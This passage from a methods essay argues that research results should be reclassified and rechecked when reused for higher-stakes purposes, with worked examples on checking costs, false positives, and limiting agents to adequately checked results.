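A result's tier can become wrong when the result is put to a new use. In the section on stakes, checking the exploratory plot would have cost $200 for a benefit of only $24, so the group was right to skip it. If a colleague later uses the plot to choose a drug target, and the possible loss and later checks are the same as for the target in that section, the benefit of checking the plot rises to $12,600. The plot itself hasn't changed, and nobody will learn that it was never checked unless someone asks.

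Results that people reuse are also more likely to be wrong than the average result in their batch. Suppose an agent plots 100 possible relationships, of which 10 are real. It detects 8 of the 10, and at the usual 5% significance threshold, an average of 4.5 of the other 90 look real by chance. Counting the 2 it missed, about 6.5% of the plots are misleading. But colleagues will want to use the 12.5 plots that seem to show a relationship, and 36% of those are false. Exposing these flukes may take new measurements rather than a reanalysis.

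The remedy is to reclassify a result each time someone puts it to a new use, such as a paper, a grant proposal or a decision about treatment. Before using the result, that person compares the new use with the short written record described in the section on regulated industries and, if the stakes are higher, arranges a more thorough check. The same rule should apply to agents, because an agent that reads a shared folder can build on an exploratory result without anyone deciding that it should. Software can prevent this by limiting agents to results that have passed a given level of checking.

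Reclassifying results when people reuse them takes much less time than checking everything to the highest standard at the start. Suppose people reuse 100 of 2,000 results, each takes five minutes to reclassify, and 10 of them need a full check of four hours. The total is about 48 hours, compared with 8,000 hours for a full check of all 2,000. But this work comes when someone is waiting to submit a paper or make a decision, and it may be harder by then because the model has been withdrawn or the logs are gone. Even if a late check takes three times as long as an early one, waiting saves work as long as fewer than a third of the results ever need a full check.
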